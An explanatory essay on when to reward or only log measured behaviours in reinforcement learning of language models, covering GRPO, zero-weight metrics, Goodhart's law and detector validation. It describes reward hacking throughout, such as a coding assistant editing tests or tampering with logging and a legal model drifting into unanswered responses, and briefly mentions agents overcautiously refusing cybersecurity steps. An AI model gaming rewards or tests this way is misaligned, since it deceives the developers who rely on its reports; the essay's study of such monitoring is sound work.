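# When to reward a measured behaviour and when only to log it

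## Rewards, logged measures and what a zero weight does

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the first stages of training, for work such as mathematics, programming and conversation. Besides the score, each run produces many other numbers, such as how long the answers are, how often the model runs a test and how often it agrees with the user. A developer can log such a number without affecting training, or make it part of the score. The difference may be one value in a configuration file, but it has larger consequences, because a number that training pushes upwards is no longer the same kind of evidence as one that is only recorded.

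The *policy* is the model being trained, which turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, such as a single answer for a chatbot or a long run of commands and file edits for a programming agent. The *goal* is what the developers want from the policy, and no single measure captures it fully.

One invented example serves throughout. A company trains a coding assistant on programming tasks. Each task comes with visible tests, which the assistant can run, and hidden tests, which it never sees. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. The developers also log four behaviours:

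- whether the assistant runs the visible tests before answering
- whether it edits test files
- how long its answer is
- how much confidence it states in the answer

Suppose the log covers 1,000 rollouts, of which 536 succeed (53.6%). The assistant runs the visible tests in 400 rollouts (40%), and 248 of those succeed (62%). Of the other 600, 288 succeed (48%). Because the success rate is 14 percentage points higher when the assistant runs the tests, a developer might well want to reward running them directly.

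### One training step

The arithmetic below follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, and the current policy attempts each task several times. The attempts at one task form a group. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question.
2. A scoring function gives every rollout a reward.
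3. The program compares each reward with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the outputs with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

Then the program draws new tasks and the slightly changed policy attempts those. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

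$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the case where a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which is also the coding assistant's case.

If the assistant attempts one task eight times and five attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. If only one attempt passes, it gets about +2.65. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the task contributes nothing to this part of the update. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero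 in such groups.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually of similar size to the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

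The division by the standard deviation is contested. It gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, because their spread is small. The same textbook reports a 2025 proposal to drop the division, and the cost of doing so: tasks that the policy almost always fails would then count for less, although a rare success on one of them may be a valuable signal. (The division also matters for anyone who adds a small bonus to the reward, a problem for the later discussion of reward forms.)

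Two other parts of the method limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push an output's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. A penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference model's. Neither changes how the method computes an advantage from a reward.

When the reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. It therefore doesn't distinguish the steps that produced the success from steps that just happened along the way. If the assistant ran the visible tests, renamed a variable, wrote a long explanation and passed, the update makes all of it somewhat more likely, including any behaviour that is only logged. DeepSeek also tried a version that scores each reasoning step, which assigns credit more precisely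 but needs a model able to judge the steps.

### A reward with several terms

The coding assistant's reward has one component. Many rewards have several, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_K m_K$$

Each $m_k$ is a measurement of the rollout and each $w_k$ is its weight. A component is a *reward term* if its weight is nonzero and a *diagnostic metric* if its weight is zero. The program still computes and logs diagnostic metrics, but they add nothing to $R$. For the coding assistant, the hidden tests have a weight of 1 and the four logged behaviours have a weight of 0. *Promotion* means using a diagnostic metric to shape training. The simplest way is to give it a nonzero weight, but using it in a filter on the training data or in a constraint would also count.

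When a metric has zero weight, its term in the sum is zero for any finite value, so $R$ is the same whether or not the metric is included. The advantages depend only on the rewards, so they and the update are also the same. Removing a correctly implemented diagnostic metric from the code in the middle of a run would not change how the policy trains.

A zero weight keeps the measurement out of the update, but the update can still change the behaviour. Suppose every task had the success rates in the log. In a large group, the mean reward would be 0.536 and the standard deviation about 0.50. Rollouts in which the assistant ran the visible tests would then have an average advantage of about +0.17, and the rest about −0.11. The update would tend to make test-running more common, even though the reward doesn't include it. On real tasks the effect could be smaller or absent. GRPO compares rollouts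 only within a task, so the 14-point gap in success rates would not carry over to the advantages if it arose because the assistant mostly runs tests on easy tasks.

Answer length can also drift because DeepSeek's objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, which spreads the penalty for a failure over the whole answer. With an advantage of −1.29, each token of a 200-token failure gets a push of about −0.0065, and each token of a 2,000-token failure gets a tenth of that. *OR Else* credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying a bias of this kind, which can favour longer responses, and with a corrected objective that uses fewer tokens. If logged length climbs, the optimiser may be the cause, so a developer should not conclude that longer answers are better, or even that the reward favours them.

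### Zero weights in software

The open-source library verifiers, from the company Prime Intellect, shows what this looks like in practice. It is a framework for defining tasks, running agents on them and scoring the results, for evaluation or for reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect's *Overview* explains. In the library's older interface an object called a `Rubric` holds a list of scoring functions and their weights. Prime Intellect documents two ways of adding to the list: `add_reward_func`, with a default weight of 1.0, and `add_metric`, with a default weight of 0.0. For the invented coding assistant the set-up might be:

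```python
rubric = vf.Rubric(funcs=[hidden_tests_pass], weights=[1.0])
rubric.add_metric(runs_visible_tests, weight=0.0)
rubric.add_metric(edits_test_files, weight=0.0)
rubric.add_metric(answer_length, weight=0.0)
rubric.add_metric(stated_confidence, weight=0.0)
```

According to Prime Intellect's *Reference*, the record of each rollout after scoring holds its reward, its advantage over the group mean and the value of every function. The same dictionary holds both reward terms and diagnostic metrics.

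An example in the Verifiers documentation on Mintlify uses response length both as a reward and as a logged metric. Correctness has a weight of 1.0, and a length score, which rises to a maximum of 1 at a thousand characters, has a weight of 0.1. The raw character count is logged with a weight of 0.0, so it doesn't affect the reward. For the question "What is 2+2?" the correct answer "4" is one character long, so its reward is 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 1.0001. A correct answer of a thousand characters would receive 1.1, so the length score rewards the policy for padding.

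In June 2026 a user of the library found an exception to the zero-weight guarantee. In *NaN metrics affect reward (even with weight=0.0)*, posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, mbronzi-saifh (2026) reported that a metric could corrupt the reward even when its weight was zero. The cause was NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers use for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. In floating-point arithmetic, almost any calculation that includes NaN gives NaN, including zero times NaN. The library multiplied every function's value by its weight and added up the products, even for zero-weight metrics, so one undefined metric made the whole reward undefined.

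The report's minimal case has two functions, a reward that always returns 1.0 and a metric that always returns NaN. The resulting reward should have been 1.0 but was NaN. This can easily happen by accident, because a programmer may well use NaN to mean "no measurement here" for a malformed rollout. In the coding example, the metric could return NaN when the assistant states no confidence. A single undefined reward also makes the group's mean undefined, and with it the advantage of every rollout in the group.

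mbronzi-saifh proposed that the library leave zero-weight terms out of the sum altogether, so that no value of a metric could reach the reward. The next day a member of the project, willccbb, objected. On this view metrics and rewards should be interchangeable, both have to be numeric, and the better remedy was probably to raise an error. mbronzi-saifh accepted that an error would help, but asked why the library had a separate `add_metric` at all if the only real difference was the customary weight.

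Leaving a zero-weight term out of the calculation guarantees that it cannot affect the reward. Raising an error stops the run over a value that was never supposed to matter, but it also exposes a broken measurement that would otherwise be logged as if it were valid data. Making metrics and rewards interchangeable is convenient for experiments, but it also means that changing a single weight can turn a metric into a reward, and a reviewer can easily miss that edit. Prime Intellect separates the two more clearly in the library's newer interface, where programmers use `@vf.metric` for values that the program only records and `@vf.reward` for values that count towards the reward.

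A NaN tends to get noticed because it makes the loss undefined. If scoring functions share data they can alter, a metric could also change a rollout's record before a reward function reads it, shifting the reward by an ordinary amount that is harder to notice. A reviewer can check for both problems by scoring the same saved rollouts, including some malformed ones, with the metric registered and with it removed. If scoring is deterministic, the rewards should match exactly.

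### Goodhart's law

Software can keep a metric out of the reward, but whether to include one is a separate question, and the standard warning about it comes from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog's repost of a first-person account apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, reports that central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

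Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the reposted account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Cambridge University Press has since put her article, which is about the auditing of British universities, online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). Her version is easier to remember but more absolute. Goodhart said that regularities *tend* to collapse, so some measures may survive being targets, and his weaker claim is safer to apply to reinforcement learning.

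Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law can apply to regularities that are statistically significant and genuine. They depend on the arrangements in place when the data were collected, and control changes those arrangements. The coding assistant's 14-point gap could likewise be real, large and repeatable, but hold only while the reward gives no credit for running tests.

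As the policy changes during training, an old reward model (a model trained to score outputs) may no longer be good enough to supervise it. *DeepSeekMath* therefore describes an iterative version of GRPO in which the reward model keeps training on fresh samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

In the economic version, people change their behaviour because they know about the target. Reinforcement learning can change a policy's behaviour even if the policy has no representation of the measure, as long as some rollouts happen to score higher and repeated updates make them more common.

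A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for the goal. *Reward hacking* is gaining reward in a way that does not serve the goal, and it includes more than outright cheating. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this for reward based on written lists of criteria. In it, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues train a policy against one automated grader and check it with a panel of three other judges. They separate two sources of divergence. In one, the training grader credits a criterion that the reference judges mark as failed. In the other, the criteria themselves are flawed, so a gap remains even when the grading is strong.

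By these definitions, the coding assistant already trains on a proxy. Its developers want working, maintainable software, but the hidden tests check only what their writers thought to check. Running the visible tests is a less direct proxy, because at best it helps the assistant pass the hidden tests, which are themselves a proxy for good code. While this behaviour has zero weight in the reward, the assistant has no incentive to run the tests just for show. With a positive weight, the assistant gets the same bonus whether it runs the tests and ignores the output or runs them and fixes the bug.

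## Choosing and checking the behaviours to log

Before anyone rewards the coding assistant for running tests, the first thing to log is a closer measure of the goal than the hidden tests, on as large a sample as is practical, to show whether the reward helps. A higher rate of test-running wouldn't show that, because the bonus raises it directly. A higher pass rate on the hidden tests would be better evidence, but those tests are already in the reward and are only a proxy for the goal.

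For the coding assistant, an experienced engineer could read 100 rollouts a week and decide whether to accept each change. These verdicts can differ a lot from the test results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would not merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

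### Four kinds of measurement

| Kind | For the coding assistant | Nearest type in online experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The goal itself, on a sample | Engineers' verdicts on 100 rollouts a week | Goal metric |
| Behaviours that a known shortcut would change | Edits to test files, code that handles only the visible test inputs | Debugging metric |
| Side effects that the reward leaves out | Deleted files, changes unrelated to the task, overstated confidence | Guardrail metric |
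| Health of the training run | Entropy, KL divergence, length, groups with no reward variation | Debugging or guardrail metric |

The last column uses categories from *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 guide by Kohavi, Tang and Xu to testing website changes on live users. Goal metrics express what the organisation ultimately wants, while driver metrics respond sooner and more sensitively. Guardrail metrics help to detect damage elsewhere or a fault in the experiment, and debugging metrics help to explain a result. The hidden-test pass rate is a driver metric because it moves at every step and stands in for the engineers' slower verdicts. A guardrail metric needs a limit rather than a target. For example, a sudden doubling in the number of files the assistant changes is worth investigating, but nobody wants to minimise that number.

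For the second row, developers can start with shortcuts that earlier training runs have produced. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort these by what the policy exploits:

- surface features that tend to raise scores, such as long answers, agreement with the user and heavy formatting
- the gap between an answer and the work behind it, for example when a model invents the reasoning for a guess
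- blind spots in the judge, which let a model conceal errors or manipulate the verdict
- the environment, where a model may rewrite tests or tamper with the logging

Which of these behaviours to log first depends on how the reward is decided. Formatting and flattery don't help code pass hidden tests, so the coding assistant's developers should start with behaviours that involve the environment. If human preferences decided the reward, they should start with length and agreement.

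The measures in the last row describe the training process. Entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are. If it falls close to zero, the attempts in a group become near copies of each other and GRPO has little to compare. KL divergence needs a label in the log because there are two versions. The `approx_kl` value in *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library RLinf, compares the policy before and after an update, whereas the penalty in GRPO compares it with a fixed reference model. The first can stay small while the second grows large, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

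RLinf also recommends the raw success rate over the logged reward for robotics tasks. The library divides that reward by episode length, so the reward can fall simply because episodes get longer.

Groups whose rewards are all equal add nothing to the advantages, as the eight-out-of-eight example showed. If the share of such groups stays above about 0.5, verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating models trained with a relative of GRPO, treats this as a sign that the reward has saturated or the tasks have the wrong difficulty. The average spread of rewards within groups usually starts to fall before then. In the language-model training that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes, 57% of groups had either all eight answers right or all eight wrong.

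### Baselines, spreads and transcripts

All of these measures need a baseline from the untrained policy, with the same tasks, sampling settings and length limit as in training. If 1% of rollouts tamper with tests after a week of training, developers can't tell whether training caused it unless they know the rate at the start. The baseline also shows how a detector behaves before training changes the rollouts it checks. Developers can measure an old checkpoint later, but only if the judge, tasks and software have stayed the same.

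An average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. The coding assistant succeeds in 53.6% of rollouts. If every task had that success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would be all right or all wrong. The average could also be 53.6% if the assistant always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, but then every group would be all right or all wrong, and GRPO would get no signal from the tests. Plotting the success rate for each task distinguishes these cases and also shows whether an overall gain comes from many tasks or a few.

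Splitting results by task can also expose faults in the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents on simulated bookings. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They used these to guide a review by language-model judges, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors or ambiguities. On the other 25, agents solved an average of 40.0% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 20.8% on the full set. Training on a faulty task would reward and penalise the wrong behaviour each time the task was used.

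Even a good set of numbers doesn't replace reading rollouts, because a developer can only count behaviours that someone has thought of. In the same analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when simulated customers pressed for an exception to company policy.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, show how reading logs can lead to a measure. Their agents scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity challenges. The researchers read some of the failures and found that agents were declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they wrote a language-model scanner that graded refusal on four levels, from none to persistent. Early versions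 sometimes carried on with the task instead of grading it, so the researchers had to make the scanner's role clearer in the prompt.

Their advice on what to read applies to training as well. Random samples are useful, and so are successes that took suspiciously few steps, rollouts close to the length limit and tasks whose results vary between attempts. Rare but serious behaviours need oversampling.

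Once a measure passes this stage, it should be compared with the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues recommend computing how common a behaviour is among successes and among failures before trying a more complex analysis. If test tampering occurs almost entirely in failed rollouts, it isn't inflating the success rate. If it is more common in successes, either the detector is wrong or the assistant has found something that raises its success rate.

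### Checking a detector against human labels

Some behaviours are easy to detect. For example, comparing files before and after a rollout shows whether the assistant edited a test. It is harder to tell whether the assistant did so to make broken code pass or because the task called for a new test, and developers usually leave that judgement to a language model. The model's error rates are unknown until someone compares its judgements with human ones.

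Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison as follows:

1. Run the detector on the saved rollouts.
2. Draw a sample that covers successes and failures, clear and uncertain verdicts, and rollouts that the detector did not flag.
3. Have people label the sample, ideally without seeing the detector's verdicts.
4. Compare the two sets of labels.

When identifying a behaviour requires judgement, several people should label each case, because they will sometimes disagree. The sample should also exclude rollouts that the developers used to refine the judge's instructions. Otherwise, cases they had already fixed will make the detector look more reliable than it is. The developers should repeat the check whenever the underlying judge model changes.

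The comparison gives two rates. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of innocent rollouts that it flags. Suppose the tampering detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that the assistant tampers with tests in 1% of rollouts. In 10,000 rollouts:

| | Tampered | Did not tamper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
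| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 5.85% of rollouts, almost six times the true rate. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any one rollout, but 99 rollouts lack the behaviour for every one that shows it, so false positives outnumber correct flags.

Real detectors have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector of failed customer-service rollouts with 63.2% recall at a 10% false positive rate. If 5% of rollouts fail, a quarter of its flags are correct, but if only 1% fail, 6% are correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

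Validating a detector also takes more labelling when the behaviour is rare. If a reviewer labels 200 of the rollouts that the tampering detector did not flag, the expected number of missed cases among them is about 0.2, so the sample will probably contain none and provide almost no information about recall. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and labelling what it finds. Here the scanner could select every rollout that changed a test file or the test configuration, which should include most of the missed cases.

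### Recovering the true rate

With known error rates, a developer can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. Write $\theta$ for the true rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. The flagged share is

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

For the tampering detector, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

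The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The labelled sample need not have the same mix of cases as the log, which helps when a behaviour is rare. Half the sample can be tampering, as long as the judge is as accurate on each kind of rollout in the sample as it is in the log.

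The corrected figure still needs an interval. If the developers estimated the 5% false positive rate from 200 innocent rollouts, of which the detector flagged 10, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected rate a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4.5%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take roughly 10,000 labelled innocent rollouts, as many as the log contains. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget between innocent and guilty rollouts, which here gives a ratio of about 11 to 1. But for behaviour this rare, it may be less work to have people check every flag.

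The assumption that causes most trouble during training is that the error rates stay fixed, because the policy whose rollouts the detector reads is changing. Three changes to the example show the effect, each time with the old error rates still in the formula:

| What changed | True rate | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate rises to 7% | 1% | 7.83% | 3.3% |
| False positive rate falls to 3% | 1% | 3.87% | −1.3% |
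| Recall halves to 45% while tampering doubles | 2% | 5.80% | 0.9% |

In the first row, the developers would see tampering appear to triple when its true rate had not changed. The second row gives an impossible negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. That is reasonable for reporting, but in a training log a negative estimate is worth keeping as a warning that the error rates are out of date. The last row is the most worrying. If the assistant finds a way of tampering that the judge seldom recognises, tampering can double while both the flagged share and the corrected estimate fall slightly.

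Comparing two checkpoints with one set of error rates has the same weakness. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, using a judge that was much better at grading one than the other. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The formula divides by recall minus the false positive rate, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's own. The tampering detector's difference is large, at 0.85, but Fiedler found that the correction also gave a confident wrong result on mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the two models nearly tied.

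How much error rates drift in a real run has to be measured. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, changing the agent's sampling temperature lowered the detector's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success) from 0.818 to 0.793. Recalibrating on new data raised it back to 0.814. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a judge whose error stayed flat through reinforcement learning on 25,600 samples per run, although its developers had calibrated it on answers from four other models. They could confirm this only because they had the correct answers. Developers without an answer key need to periodically label a fresh sample from the current policy and re-estimate both error rates.

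The units have to match as well. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in a production system for multi-turn transactions. The judge's recall of about 0.2 was a share of defect *patterns*, but the flagged rate was a share of conversation *turns*, so putting both into the formula gives only an order of magnitude. Nobody had measured the false positive rate. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is weak evidence about the true rate, which is right for a judge that misses four cases in five. It also concludes that any nonzero rate from such a judge is an undercount, but this holds only if false positives are rare. False positives make the tampering detector's raw rate nearly six times too high.

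### Rewarding legal style

A small experiment shows what a logged measure of the goal can reveal and how a badly chosen diagnostic can fail. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question from the benchmark LegalBench. They used GRPO with eight attempts per question. The reward counted citations, legal vocabulary and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They scored each feature relative to its average and spread in 24 rollouts of the untrained model and capped it at three standard deviations. They gave correctness zero weight and only logged it, as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

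The reward rose steadily over 476 training steps. On 320 questions from outside the training set, the results before and after were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
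| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model's accuracy of 0.500 is what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, so it had little skill to lose. Accuracy fell entirely because the model gave a smaller share of formatted answers, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072.

The logged response lengths explain much of this. The program cut responses off at 256 tokens, and the prompt required the answer to come last. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 in the second half of training. Longer responses earned more reward up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, so training favoured responses that ran up to the limit and could be cut off before the answer.

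Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but they don't establish whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or the length limit cut its answers off. Running the trained model again with a larger limit would help to distinguish the two, but they had not done so. They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. The proof assumes that adding an answer line leaves the rewarded features unchanged, so the same text gets the same reward with or without an answer. Never answering then gets a higher reward only if responses with answers are shorter or plainer. For now, the length limit is the simpler explanation.

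The correctness log was less useful than it could have been because it combined right, wrong and missing answers into one average score. Before training, about 50% of responses were right (+1), 40% were wrong (−1) and 10% had no answer (0), for an average of about +0.10. Afterwards the shares were about 7%, 4% and 89%, for an average of about +0.03. A developer watching only the average would have seen it stay near zero while nearly all the answers disappeared. Logging the three shares separately would have made the collapse obvious early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at that point, so a developer waiting for it to become large would have noticed nothing.

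This workshop paper tested one model with one random seed and one set of reward weights. The higher accuracy among the remaining answers rests on about 35 responses, and on the smaller set accuracy fell to one right answer out of five. The reward also left out correctness, which few developers would do for a model they meant to use. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen and that unrewarded measures can expose it, but not how often a reward that includes correctness would lead to the same result.

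### Diagnostics that share features with the reward

Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a diagnostic to warn of this kind of failure. Their Confidence Theater Score combined the three features that the reward counted (citations, legal terms and length) into a number between 0 and 1, where a high value meant a response that looked very lawyerly. Length dominated the score and was also the feature that training changed most.

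The score averaged 0.836 before training and 0.982 afterwards. On the smaller evaluation set, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 at first, but by the end nearly every response scored close to the maximum, and almost all of them were wrong. The score and the reward had risen for the same reason. The score could no longer be used to distinguish responses, and it contained no information about quality that the reward lacked. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic for reward hacking must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

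As a rule of thumb, developers should not check a reward with a diagnostic built from the features that the reward counts. If the coding assistant earns a bonus for running tests, a "diligence score" that counts test runs will rise whether or not the assistant has become more diligent. It is better to check whether the assistant changes its code after a failed test, and how the engineers judge the finished work. Developers should still log the rewarded features. In the legal experiment, response length was a poor measure of quality, but nobody could have traced the missing answers to the token limit without it.

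A diagnostic's dependence on the rewarded feature can be harder to notice when the diagnostic is a language-model judge. The judge may give longer answers higher scores even if its instructions don't mention length. Developers can test for this on saved rollouts by changing only the rewarded feature, for instance by padding an explanation or adding a test run whose output the assistant ignores. If the judge's score rises, the diagnostic depends on that feature. Separately designed monitors can also fail together, as later experiments show.

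A diagnostic can be independent of the reward and still be too weak. Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether citations had a plausible form, such as a believable year and volume number. The reward did not include this check. On the smaller set, their program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's output, and all 12 passed. The most frequent, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. For a bare case name, the check required only that each party's name have at least three letters, so it could not show whether the case existed. Finding that out would require searching a case-law database.

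## How a rewarded measure comes apart from the goal

The plausibility check on case names was a weak measure even though nobody rewarded it, but a much better measure can still fail once it is rewarded. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Training may select for noise in the measure (regressional Goodhart), push behaviour into a range nobody has observed (extremal), reward a symptom instead of a cause (causal), or lead the policy to exploit the measurement itself (adversarial). All four can occur in one training run, and some only waste effort while others make the policy worse.

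### Selection on noise

Suppose a language-model judge grades the coding assistant's work. Each grade is the rollout's true value to the developers plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rollout with a grade of 2 then has an expected true value of only 1, because the value and the error vary equally and so, on average, each contributes half of the grade.

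Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For a goal value $V$ and an error $X$, both normal with mean 0, the expected value at a metric score of $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, a grade of 2 would predict a value of just 0.4.

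Selection makes the shortfall larger in absolute terms. If the developers keep the best-graded of 100 rollouts, its grade will average about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8. Choosing by true value would have given an average true value of about 2.5. The selected rollout is still far better than a random one. Gao and colleagues point out that if such noise were the only problem, the goal value would always rise with the metric.

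*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that error from noisy grades seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount each grade. Discounting corrects the developers' expectations, but it doesn't help them choose if, for example, every grade is halved, because the ranking stays the same. It changes their choice only when some grades are noisier than others, such as when some tasks have fewer tests.

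In reinforcement learning, random errors in the judge's grades largely average out over many updates and mainly slow training down. But if the judge keeps making the same error, such as overrating any answer that mentions edge cases, the error doesn't average out, and the policy can learn to write answers that trigger it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normal noise is mild because very large errors are extremely rare. An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. The table below leaves the goal value unchanged and compares normal noise with heavy-tailed noise of the same mean and standard deviation (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

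| Metric score | Expected goal value, normal noise | Expected goal value, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed metric is at least as informative as the other metric. Above 3, a high score most likely comes from one large error, and the expected goal value falls back towards 0, the average for all rollouts. Few logged rollouts would score above 5, so a developer who compared the two metrics on the log could easily prefer the worse one.

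Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the measure's error is independent of the goal value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value among rollouts that score above a threshold on the measure approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value instead grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

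A KL penalty may not prevent the problem. Suppose the original policy, before training, earns a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy behaves identically except that it earns $t$ with probability $1/t$. The new policy's average reward is about one point higher. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when $t = 100$, and about 0.013 when $t = 1{,}000$. The same gain therefore requires less divergence as the error in the reward becomes more extreme. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. Whether training finds one depends on how the optimiser behaves.

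For the coding assistant, a reward for making programs faster could have this kind of error. If the reward is the old running time divided by the new one, a timer that wrongly records almost zero for the new time produces a ratio in the thousands. A pass or fail reward on the hidden tests is bounded, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents the failure. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives partial protection. In a group of eight, a single outlier gets an advantage of at most about +2.65, however large its reward. But the other seven then all get about −0.38, so good and bad work among them get nearly the same update.

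The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, although one set of random token sequences gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, and found that producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. However, light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and the theorem that makes light-tailed errors reassuring assumes that the error is independent of the goal value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

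### Outside the logged range

Suppose that in the coding assistant's log, rollouts with more test runs succeed more often, and no rollout has more than four runs. The developers add a bonus for every run. After some training, the assistant runs the tests 60 times per task and fills its context with test output before it has finished the fix. The log was accurate, but it had no data on rollouts with more than four runs.

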